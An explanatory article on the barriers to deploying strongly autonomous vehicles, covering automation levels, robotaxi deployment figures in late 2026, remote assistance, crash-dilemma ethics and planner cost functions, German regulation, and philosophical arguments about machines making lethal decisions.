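# Barriers to deploying driverless vehicles that act without a human operator

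## What is a strongly autonomous vehicle, and how many are on the road?

A driverless vehicle is a car, van or truck that travels on public roads while software steers, brakes and accelerates. Universities and carmakers, often with military money, built experimental ones from the 1980s on. In 2020 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, became the first company to offer taxi rides with no driver. By late 2026 these robotaxis operated routinely in parts of more than a dozen American cities and several Chinese ones, and the first driverless trucks were hauling freight.

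A strongly autonomous vehicle makes all driving decisions, including in emergencies, with no human in it or elsewhere who can take over in time. The word "driverless" is less precise, and this matters most in an emergency. Suppose a child runs into the road a second and a half ahead of the car. In a car with cruise control and lane-keeping, the person at the wheel has to brake. In a test car with a safety driver, the software may brake first, but a trained employee is ready to correct it. In a robotaxi with an empty front seat, only the software can decide what to do before the car reaches the child, so the robotaxi is strongly autonomous.

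The words "in time" matter most. A worker who needs ten seconds to reach the vehicle by video link may be a great help at a blocked junction, but would connect too late to help the child.

### Levels of automation and the limits of a domain

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of driving automation by what the human and the system are each supposed to do.

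| Level | SAE's name | Who drives | Who must act when the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Human | Human |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Human, with help on steering or speed | Human |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Human, with help on both | Human |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | Human, when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System, in limited conditions | System |
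| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System, in all conditions | System |

The levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars, so one car can drive at Level 4 on some streets and at Level 2 on others. They also describe intended roles, so a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language glossary, has a good test for the lower levels: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which private owners use, requires the driver to pay attention, so it counts as driver assistance despite its name.

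The important difference here is between Levels 3 and 4. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) bases it on who is responsible when the system can't keep driving, which has little to do with driving skill. A Level 3 system may hand over to a human, but a Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition (a stable state, usually a stop) without human help.

Level 4 and strong autonomy are closely related, but a Level 4 vehicle is not always strongly autonomous. SAE grades the design, so a Level 4 prototype keeps its grade even with an alert safety driver on board. It is not strongly autonomous on that trip, because the driver can still take the wheel.

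A Level 4 vehicle is also limited to an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its driving system is designed to work. One company's domain might be a single neighbourhood in dry weather, another's the freeways between two depots. *Setting AI in context* (2022) notes that engineers have no agreed way to describe such a domain or to argue that the description is complete. This will make safety claims harder to support, because any claim that a vehicle is safe holds only for the conditions that somebody specified.

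A Level 5 vehicle has no limits on its operating domain, and no company runs a Level 5 service. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) did not expect one for decades, though that forecast is two years old and the field has moved quickly since. Most services called "driverless" are therefore strongly autonomous only within a limited domain. That domain can also shrink suddenly. Waymo stopped its freeway rides across the country in November 2026 after California's regulator intervened, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

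### From sensors to steering

Inside its domain, the vehicle repeats a cycle of four steps many times a second. First, perception software turns raw sensor data into a picture of the lanes, signals, vehicles and people nearby. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox use lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, alongside other sensors, while Tesla's robotaxis rely on eight cameras. Second, prediction software assigns probabilities to what each of those road users may do in the next few seconds. For example, a cyclist will probably go straight on, but might swerve round a parked van. Third, a planner compares possible paths for the vehicle and picks one, weighing the risk of collision against traffic law, progress and comfort. Finally, a controller converts that path into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure. Some newer systems use one large neural network, trained to do several of these jobs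 together. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) notes that the vehicle relies on a probability model of how others behave to avoid risk, and that crashes can happen when human drivers depart from the model.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

Many driverless vehicles call a human when the planner finds no acceptable path or cannot interpret the scene. Some critics therefore doubt that these vehicles are autonomous at all. Whether that doubt is fair depends on what the human can do.

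In remote assistance, a distant worker gives advice or permission to a vehicle that still drives itself, whereas in remote driving the worker steers and brakes. SAE defined the two separately in its 2021 revision, as Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* reported. Most American companies say they offer only assistance. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told a US senator that staff at the trucking company Aurora cannot drive its trucks remotely, and that if a truck's call goes unanswered, it will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. At Waymo, a special response team in the United States can move a vehicle that has already stopped, as The Star's *Waymo defends use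 of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported.

In an emergency, such as a child in the road, the car's software has to respond without waiting for a human. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent to some 43 vehicles. The agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A car at 40 miles per hour covers about 18 metres a second. If the answer takes as long to travel as the request, a car contacting an overseas centre travels roughly 9 metres during transmission alone, in addition to the distance it covers while the agent assesses the situation and decides what to advise.

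Markey's office has a better point about ordinary driving. It questioned seven companies, and every one refused to disclose how often its vehicles call for help. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a fleet needs advice every few miles or once a month, though these would be different products. The companies answered that their systems reject bad advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. Human judgement and human error can therefore affect what a strongly autonomous vehicle does. The car still meets the definition, since the agent could not have taken over in time, but "no human involved" is a poor description of these services.

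### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest operator in the United States. In November 2026, it was providing more than half a million trips a week on surface streets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) put the fleet at 4,000 vehicles in October, which is consistent with the 3,871 that a software recall covered earlier that year. The cars had reached 15 US cities by August (The Star, 2026, *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*).

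The cars are spread unevenly across cities. Bloomberg's estimates, cited by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, put more than 1,200 in San Francisco in September, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only about 100 in Dallas and a few dozen in Denver. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week, and that nearly half of the miles it drives there carry no passenger. Mileage is therefore a poor measure of how much transport the cars provide, though it is a fair measure of the public's exposure to them.

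Tesla began running some cars in Austin without a safety monitor in January 2026, and by November it had unsupervised service in eight metropolitan areas: Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a safety driver, so that service was not strongly autonomous. On 17 November Texas had 1,507 driverless Teslas and 1,321 Waymos registered, as IT之家 reported in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). By 4 December the number of Teslas had risen to 1,958, and well over half of those were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals.

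IT之家 notes that an entry in the register does not mean that a car has begun to carry passengers. Comparing distance driven gives a different result from counting entries. Tesla's robotaxis had covered a little over 3.3 million unsupervised miles in total by October 2026, while Waymo's fleet was already driving more than four million miles a week in February.

Zoox is smaller, but its vehicles were built as robotaxis from the start. Federal regulators have allowed it to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles without steering wheels over two years, and more than half a million people have ridden in its robotaxis, as Funk (2026) reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*.

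China has the other large concentration of robotaxis. Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide have all carried passengers there with nobody at the wheel, in cities including Beijing and Guangzhou. Apollo Go has had an especially large operation in Wuhan. Baidu counted about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, though that figure is now more than a year old.

Trucks are at an earlier stage. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in March that they were only beginning to roll out, with support from remote staff. Aurora, Kodiak AI and PlusAI had driverless trucks by December, when AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* listed a new record-keeping tool for them. The tool lets a haulier log the autonomous part of a journey without assigning the hours to a driver. However, in May 2025, weeks after its first driverless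 runs in Texas, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer.

These numbers are much higher than in 2020 but far lower than the industry once promised. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020. Tesla's public service opened in 2025, with a human monitor in each car. Tesla also missed a far more modest forecast. In January 2026 it planned to enter seven more cities by the middle of the year, but by the end of June it had opened in two. Waymo's targets also deserve some caution. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives them as 8,000 vehicles by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

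### Why being able to drive is not enough

Half a million trips a week make it reasonable to suppose that a vehicle can drive, meaning that it completes ordinary trips in its domain and crashes no more often than a careful person would. Calling a vehicle strongly autonomous seems to require four further claims, which do not follow from this one.

One barrier is that the vehicle may make decisions that kill people. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* argues that even a perfectly functioning automated vehicle cannot avoid every collision, because other road users are unpredictable and a fast vehicle has little room to manoeuvre. Some of its decisions will therefore end in injury or death. Whether it is acceptable for a machine to make such decisions is a moral question that driving tests, however long, are not designed to answer.

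Skill in traffic also doesn't guarantee that the vehicle can always stop safely. The standard response to uncertainty is to slow down, pull over, stop and switch on the hazard lights. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) collects evidence that a stopped vehicle can itself block a road or hold up an emergency crew.

Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough, and also the evidence that results. A vehicle can be safe even if proving it would be too expensive. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of a series of expert workshops, warned that a lack of assurance could push development costs to uneconomic levels. It added that an assurance argument is useful only in the context it was made for, so developers may have to pay to redo part of the work for a new city or when traffic changes. Waymo says its vehicles have far fewer crashes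 than human drivers, but even that record comes from particular roads and particular software.

Finally, the law has to accommodate driverless vehicles. Traffic rules, vehicle standards and liability law developed on the assumption that a person would be in the driver's seat. Zoox's vehicles, for example, had already carried hundreds of thousands of people, but a regulator still caps how many may be on the road.

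Driving skill is evidence on every one of these points, and on some it may turn out to be most of the evidence. A vehicle that hardly ever crashes will hardly ever make a lethal decision, will seldom need to stop in a bad place, and will have an easier time with insurers and legislators. But skill is not a substitute for the missing premises. A low crash rate reduces the number of lethal decisions but doesn't settle who may make them, and a statute that requires a driver still applies however well the vehicle drives.

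A claim can be true even if it does not follow from a vehicle's ability to drive. For example, Waymo operates lawfully on the streets of Phoenix, so a company has already overcome the legal obstacle, at least in that city.

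## Do driverless vehicles have to choose whom to hit?

The best-known moral worry about driverless cars is the unavoidable-crash dilemma, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone and the choice of manoeuvre decides whom. Suppose two people step into the road too close for the car to stop, and the only way round them crosses a pavement where a third person is standing. A human driver would act on reflex, and a court would make allowances for that. The car's software follows priorities that engineers chose months earlier, with time to think, for every car of the same model, so the result looks like a policy about who gets hurt.

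Driverless vehicles probably very rarely have to choose whom to hit, and braking hard is usually the best response when they do. But on every trip, their software has to choose how to divide smaller risks among road users.

### From runaway trams to cars

The dilemma comes from the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. In Foot's example, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer it from one track to another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on the other, and most people think the driver should steer towards the one. Foot compared this with a judge who could save five hostages from a mob by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Here too, one person would die and five would be saved, yet most people think the judge must not do it. Foot used the examples to explain why these judgments differ, and did not intend them as guidance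 for designing vehicles.

*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), a proposal for training cars on human moral judgements, accepts that Foot never meant to write an engineering specification, but argues that her thought experiment has become one because every junction where a collision is imminent is "in some form, a trolley problem". The physics of tyres makes that claim doubtful, but many researchers started from the same assumption, which led them to ask the public what cars should do.

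### What people say they want

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys of 1,928 American residents in total. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians would be saved, and averaged only 23% when it was just one.

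People approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, and were happy for others to own them, but did not want to ride in one themselves. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that always protected its passengers, and 19 for one that minimised casualties even if that meant sacrificing them both.

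Psychologists call this a social dilemma because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer has a reason to want an exception. Governments often solve such problems by regulation. But in the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car fell from 59 without a regulation requiring cars to minimise deaths to 21 with one. The researchers concluded that the regulation might increase deaths overall if it put people off a technology that was safer in other respects.

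People gave these answers in 2015, for 25 cents, about cars none of them could buy. The gap also matters less for a robotaxi than for a private car. A robotaxi passenger buys a ride and doesn't choose the car's ethical settings, and on nearly half of Waymo's Californian miles there is no passenger to sacrifice. A company selling cars to families has a stronger incentive to favour the people inside.

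In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) surveyed far more people about many more kinds of victim. Visitors to their website saw a car that could not avoid an accident (in the published example, its brakes had failed) and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each session contained 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the number of people on each side, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

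Worldwide, users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. They also preferred, less strongly, to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

The researchers then sorted 130 countries into three clusters by how their users answered. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in the Western cluster, which covers North America and much of Europe. It was strongest in the Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and places with French influence, where users also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women. Users in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians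 who crossed illegally.

It is unclear whether these results should guide programmers. The sample consisted of people who chose to play, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. They also acknowledge that the scenarios were technologically unrealistic, since they assumed the car could identify every character correctly and predict with certainty who would die. A car's sensors cannot distinguish an executive from a homeless person, and designing a car to make that distinction would be alarming.

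Even a better sample would not show that cars should follow the preferences people report. If many people prefer to save executives, that is a reason to distrust the preference, and hardly a reason to build it into cars. Awad and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that governments which refuse to favour children will face a backlash when a car kills one, and should have an explanation ready. This is sensible advice about explaining a policy, but it doesn't show which policy is right. The game also didn't let players choose to brake, which is what an engineer would try first.

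### Why braking in a straight line usually wins

Davnall (2019) argues in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* that the dilemma mostly disappears for a real car on a real road. If no other vehicle is involved and the car would collide with something whether it went straight or swerved, it should always brake as hard as it can without skidding and keep straight.

The argument begins with grip. A car can slow down or turn only through the small patches of rubber that touch the road. A rolling tyre holds the road by static friction, which has a maximum. If the total force on the tyre exceeds that maximum, the tyre starts to slide, and a sliding tyre grips less well. Braking and steering both draw on this one budget. Because the two forces act at right angles, engineers commonly approximate the limit as

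*b*² + *s*² ≤ *m*²

where *b* is the braking deceleration, *s* the sideways acceleration from steering, and *m* the most that the tyres can deliver.

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, its tyres can deliver 8 metres per second squared of acceleration, and a person is 10 metres ahead. If the car brakes in a straight line, it reaches the person at about 21 km/h. If it uses 5 of the 8 for turning, it has about 6.2 left for braking and is still moving at about 30 km/h after 10 metres, so it would hit anyone in its new path harder. Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of dying at 50 km/h was more than twice the risk at 40 km/h and more than five times the risk at 30 km/h.

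A swerving car is also more likely to spin, and a spinning car may hit something with its side, which protects occupants poorly. In the crash data Davnall uses, a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 mph is 3% in a frontal collision and 25% in a side collision.

The second part of the argument is that a driving system has to estimate outcomes that the trolley problem stipulates as certain. Its sensors view a crowd from the side and can miss a person standing behind another. A sturdy adult may survive a blow that would kill a frail one, and clothing hides the difference. Children who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement, into the path of a swerving vehicle. To justify swerving, the software would need evidence that the harm ahead was so much worse that it outweighed the higher speed and the loss of control, and it will rarely have that evidence. Braking leads to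 a fairly predictable harm at the lowest possible speed, while the outcome of swerving is much less certain. Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Google's X project, had reached the same conclusion by 2016, saying that "the answer is almost always 'slam on the brakes'".

The argument is convincing for the case it describes, but Davnall also sees no good reason for a car ever to prefer swerving when its own motion is the main source of danger. That seems too strong. At 100 km/h the car in the example needs about 48 metres to stop, but it could move two metres sideways in about 25. If the next lane is empty, steering avoids the collision. Davnall answers that the grip and the surface would be uncertain, which is a fair worry about a grass verge but less of one about a dry, mapped lane in full view of the sensors. If software is allowed to steer into an empty lane, somebody also has to decide how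 probable it must be that the lane is empty, which brings back some of the weighing that the argument was supposed to remove.

An emergency stop works less well when the danger is another vehicle. Stopping does little to soften the impact if a lorry drifts out of its lane and comes straight at the car, and braking hard may cause a crash if a lorry is following too closely. Davnall admits that these cases have no equally easy answer, and defends the emergency stop in them only as a policy good enough to consider.

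*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes an exercise in which braking cannot help because the driverless car has already stopped. The car is empty and waiting at a red light. A car with a human driver approaches from the left on green, and a pedestrian steps out in front of that car. The driverless car calculates that the other car will hit the pedestrian. It could move forward to block the other car or stay where it is.

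Gerdes and Thornton (2015), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, had already suggested that a car has a duty not to cause collisions, but no duty to sacrifice itself in a collision that would otherwise not involve it. Under this principle, the car in this case stays where it is. It has good practical reasons to do so, because the calculation may be wrong and blocking the road endangers the other driver. But the principle is a moral rule about responsibility, so physical facts, such as those about tyres, cannot establish it.

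Davnall's argument also assumes that the car can make an emergency stop because it has been properly serviced and its brakes work. When the brakes have failed, as in the Moral Machine's example, going straight no longer has the advantage of a lower impact speed. Davnall replies that brakes on modern vehicles seldom fail without warning, and that a driverless car should require servicing long before they do. This makes the case rare but doesn't settle what the car should do when it happens. Even with the best possible braking, a car cannot always stop in time.

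Nobody knows how many real dilemmas remain. Awad and colleagues point out that drivers who die in crashes cannot report whether they faced one, and survivors may not have noticed. If one arose every 100 million miles, a rate invented for illustration, Waymo's fleet would meet about two a year at the four million miles a week it was driving in February. The software will do something in each case, even if nobody has considered what it should do.

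### The gap beside a cyclist

When a driverless car overtakes a cyclist, a wider gap protects the cyclist but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. No single overtake involves choosing a victim, and almost all of them hurt nobody. Over millions of overtakes, however, the size of the gap affects how many cyclists and how many car occupants end up in hospital.

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, presented a case of this kind to 18 specialists, twelve from universities and six from industry. A car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty for now. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law. The researchers used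 the interviews to build a framework that lets a car depart from a traffic rule when strict obedience would undermine an important value, provided that the departure can be justified. Eighteen experts cannot represent all road users, but a robotaxi might face this situation on any working day.

Gerdes and Thornton show how such priorities become code. A planner commonly gives each possible path a cost and takes the cheapest. In their simplest example, the cost has two parts:

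*J* = *C*₁ × (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + *C*₂ × (sum of squared changes in steering angle)

Raising *C*₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car wander a little from its path, and lowering it does the reverse. Engineers can add further terms for risk, delay or breaking a traffic rule. Weighing these terms against each other resembles consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Engineers can instead use a constraint, which excludes a path however well it scores on the other terms. This resembles deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they would do.

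In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane. If the lane markings are hard constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle and stays there, but if crossing a marking only incurs a penalty, the car waits for a clear road and goes round.

Hard constraints also create a technical version of the dilemma, because sometimes no path satisfies all of them. Engineers then use soft constraints, which the car obeys when it can satisfy them all and which otherwise add a very large penalty to any path that violates them. The relative sizes of the penalties determine which constraint the car violates. Gerdes and Thornton propose that the car should give highest priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then anything else.

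This ranking does not require the car to estimate injuries, which is both a practical and a moral advantage. A car that minimised expected injury might steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without, which would penalise people for wearing helmets. But the ranking is crude, because taken literally it treats a gentle knock to a pedestrian as worse than a head-on crash that could kill a family.

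### How a planner trades one person's risk against another's

In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) tried to weigh risks more finely. Their planner generates many possible paths and estimates a risk for each road user on each path. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash records and depends on mass, speed, the angle and point of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. They deliberately left out age and sex.

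Any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk is out, unless every path does. The planner then compares the remaining paths by their costs for comfort, progress and risk. The risk cost is

*J*risk = *w*B *J*B + *w*E *J*E + *w*M *J*M − *w*B *J*R

*J*B is the average risk across everyone involved, *J*E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people, and *J*M grows with the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. *J*R discounts the risk to people responsible for the danger, for example by breaking traffic rules. The *w* terms are weights, and choosing their values involves much of the ethical judgment.

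This example uses invented numbers to show how much the result depends on them. A driverless car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist while another car, with only its driver inside, approaches. If the first car leaves a narrow gap, it has a 10 in 10,000 chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.8. If it leaves a wide gap, that chance falls to 1 in 10,000, but there is a 10 in 10,000 chance of a head-on collision, with a harm of 0.5 to each of the two people in the cars. The table uses only the first two terms of the formula and gives risks in units of 1 in 10,000.

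| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to cyclist | 8 | 0.8 |
| Risk to passenger | 0 | 5 |
| Risk to oncoming driver | 0 | 5 |
| Average risk (*J*B) | 2.67 | 3.6 |
| Average difference (*J*E) | 5.33 | 2.8 |
| Cost if only the average counts | **2.67** | 3.6 |
| Cost if both count equally | 8.0 | **6.4** |

With the same sensors, predictions and physics, a planner that minimises average risk passes close to the cyclist, while one that weights equality as heavily as average risk moves out to leave more room. Moving out raises total expected harm by 35%, but one person no longer bears all of it.

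Neither weighting is obviously right. The first lets cyclists bear all the added risk when people in a car hurry. The second has an odd feature that philosophers call levelling down. If equality has more weight than the average, the formula counts raising the risk to both people in cars by the same small amount as an improvement, even when the cyclist gains nothing.

A maximum acceptable risk can avoid the choice in this case. If the limit is 4 in 10,000 for any one person, both ways of overtaking exceed it, so the car waits behind the cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues use a similar scene to explain their threshold. Waiting delays the car, though, and someone still has to set the limit.

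The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a selfish version that considered only the car's own risk. The highest recorded risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner, while the highest risks to the car were similar. However, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists in the simulated crashes was about the same with both planners, perhaps because there were so few crashes. The other road users did not react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term. The researchers used equal weights only as an example, because they think society should set them. The test therefore shows that a planner can shift estimated risk away from vulnerable people, but it is weaker evidence that fewer of them would be hurt.

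Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the mixture of principles. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can conflict. The table shows that they can. This conflict may be less damaging than it sounds, because people who care about both total harm and fairness face it too.

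Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection, that the earlier planner assessed risk only from the car's position. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may calculate that the move is safe, while the other driver doesn't know it is coming. Their planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car and computes the risk from that person's side as well. They ran 683 scenarios with three settings: one counted only the car's perspective, one counted only everyone else's, and a collective one averaged the two.

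The collective setting reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the selfish setting, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The purely altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it put so much risk on the car. As in the earlier study, the other vehicles did not react, and the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand. If the result holds on real roads, a modest regard for others would add fairly little risk for the passenger. That would ease the conflict between approving of such a car and being willing to buy one, at least in everyday driving.

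### What Germany decided

The German government asked for rules on driverless cars before it had any to regulate. Its Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published twenty. Rule 5 requires designers to keep dilemmas from arising, through defensive driving, better brakes and limits on where the cars operate. That leaves open what a car should do when these measures fail.

In rule 8 the Commission concluded that nobody can program a choice between one human life and another so that it is "ethically unquestionable". Such choices depend on the situation, including the unpredictable behaviour of the people in it. A human driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully under German law, but a court may later find that the driver was not culpable. A programmer has to write a general rule in advance and cannot rely on that kind of judgement.

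Rule 9 prohibits programmers from distinguishing between possible victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and from offsetting victims against one another. General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable" under the rule. It also prohibits people who help create traffic risks from sacrificing those who do not.

The ban on offsetting victims against one another seems to conflict with the permission to reduce their number. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving responded by comparing such programming to compulsory vaccination. Before a journey, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them.

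The vaccination argument is a good one, but it requires the program to reduce each person's risk equally, which is a demanding condition. The narrow overtake in the table doesn't meet it, because although that path has the lowest total risk, cyclists bear all of it.

The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules on 23 August 2017, as Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* reported. In 2021 parliament put part of the rules into the Road Traffic Act. Section 1e of the act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), as amended, requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human lives, it must not weight those lives by personal characteristics.

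This makes it unlawful in Germany to design a car to follow the preference for sparing the young found in the Moral Machine experiment. The same section does not settle whether a car may endanger one person to save two, and it gives no weights for a planner like the one in the example, so a manufacturer could comply with it and still choose either gap.

Recent authors disagree about who should decide the rest. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, reviews a book in which Paulo and Kirchmair insist that "we the people" have to decide whom cars save. *The Ethical Decision Head* proposes that the car learn from human feedback, as chatbots do when developers train them on which answers people prefer. Bonnefon and colleagues found that people praise one kind of car but would ride in another, and the paper treats this inconsistency as a feature of moral reasoning. That is awkward for a car, because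 its software would have to act on one of the two preferences. A system that learned faithfully from the Moral Machine's players would also learn to favour children over pensioners, and its makers would have to remove that preference before they could sell the car in Germany.

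## Is it wrong to let a machine make a decision that kills?

Some philosophers would object to driverless cars even if engineers and legislators agreed on every weight in a car's planner and the car handled emergencies at least as well as a careful driver. Their objection is that a machine would still be making decisions that sometimes kill. They developed most of their arguments to oppose autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator. The arguments are weaker against cars, but they give some reason to think that the people who design and approve a driverless car have duties that a low crash rate alone does not fulfill.

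### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, sets out one of them roughly like this:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if people can reduce moral judgment to rules.
2. Nobody can reduce moral judgment to rules.
3. Therefore, a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

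The claim about rules has respectable support from John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Danaher finds this plausible but far from certain, and points out that a machine can learn from examples without anyone writing the rules down. His reply has become stronger since 2015, because some newer systems use one large neural network for much of the driving.

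The other argument does not depend on rules. Applied to a car, it goes:

1. Whoever makes a life-and-death decision ought to make it for the right reasons, such as concern for the people at risk.
2. A machine has no concern for anyone, so it cannot act for those reasons.
3. Therefore, a machine's life-and-death decisions are always morally defective, even when a good person would have done the same.
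4. Therefore, there is a moral reason not to leave such decisions to machines.

In *Autonomised harming*, Eggert (2023) defends a similar view. She thinks a moral agent must be able to notice moral considerations, weigh them and want to get the answer right. We would not appoint a psychopath as a criminal judge, even one who reliably passed the correct sentences. But she accepts that nobody needs these abilities to sort recycling, and she leaves open which other tasks require them.

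Emergency braking is probably closer to the recycling. When a child runs out a second and a half ahead of the car, a human driver has no time to weigh moral reasons either. Drivers show concern for others earlier, when they slow down near a school or decide not to drive after drinking. A robotaxi's engineers make the corresponding choices, and they can make them out of concern for children.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also relied on just war theory, which requires soldiers to fight with the right intention. We ask much less of drivers. A driver who stops at a crossing only because he fears a fine does not wrong the people crossing.

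Even in war, outcomes matter as well as the reasons behind a decision to kill. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgment who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgment that does so 5% of the time. Innocent people nearby would have good reason to prefer the machine. Eggert treats a machine's lack of moral understanding as a reason against letting it decide, but one that other reasons can outweigh. A large reduction in road deaths would surely outweigh it. The objection would matter more if the car were only about as safe as a human driver.

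### When nobody is to blame

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person is fairly responsible, because no person made the decision or could foresee it. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow used the idea against autonomous weapons in 2007. The same argument against cars would be:

1. It is wrong to use a machine that may wrongfully kill people unless someone would be responsible for those deaths.
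2. People are responsible only for what they could control or foresee.
3. Nobody controls a strongly autonomous car in an emergency, and its designers cannot foresee everything it will do.
4. The car cannot be responsible either, because it cannot suffer a punishment or understand blame.
5. Therefore, it is wrong to use the car.

Suppose a car's software estimates a 2% chance that a cyclist will swerve. She swerves, and the car kills her. The passenger was reading, and the engineers had tested the software carefully but had never seen this pattern. It is hard to say who deserves blame.

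Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, consider who could be held responsible for a crash. The manufacturer is the obvious candidate, but heavy liability might stop companies from developing cars that would save lives. The state could instead require the user to watch the road and intervene, but that would be fair only if the user had a real chance of preventing the crash. In the German statistics they cite, cars had about one injury accident every 1.46 million kilometres. The user of a safer car would have to stay alert for even longer, with nothing to do. They argue that if the state blamed that person for a death, it would be committing a kind of defamation.

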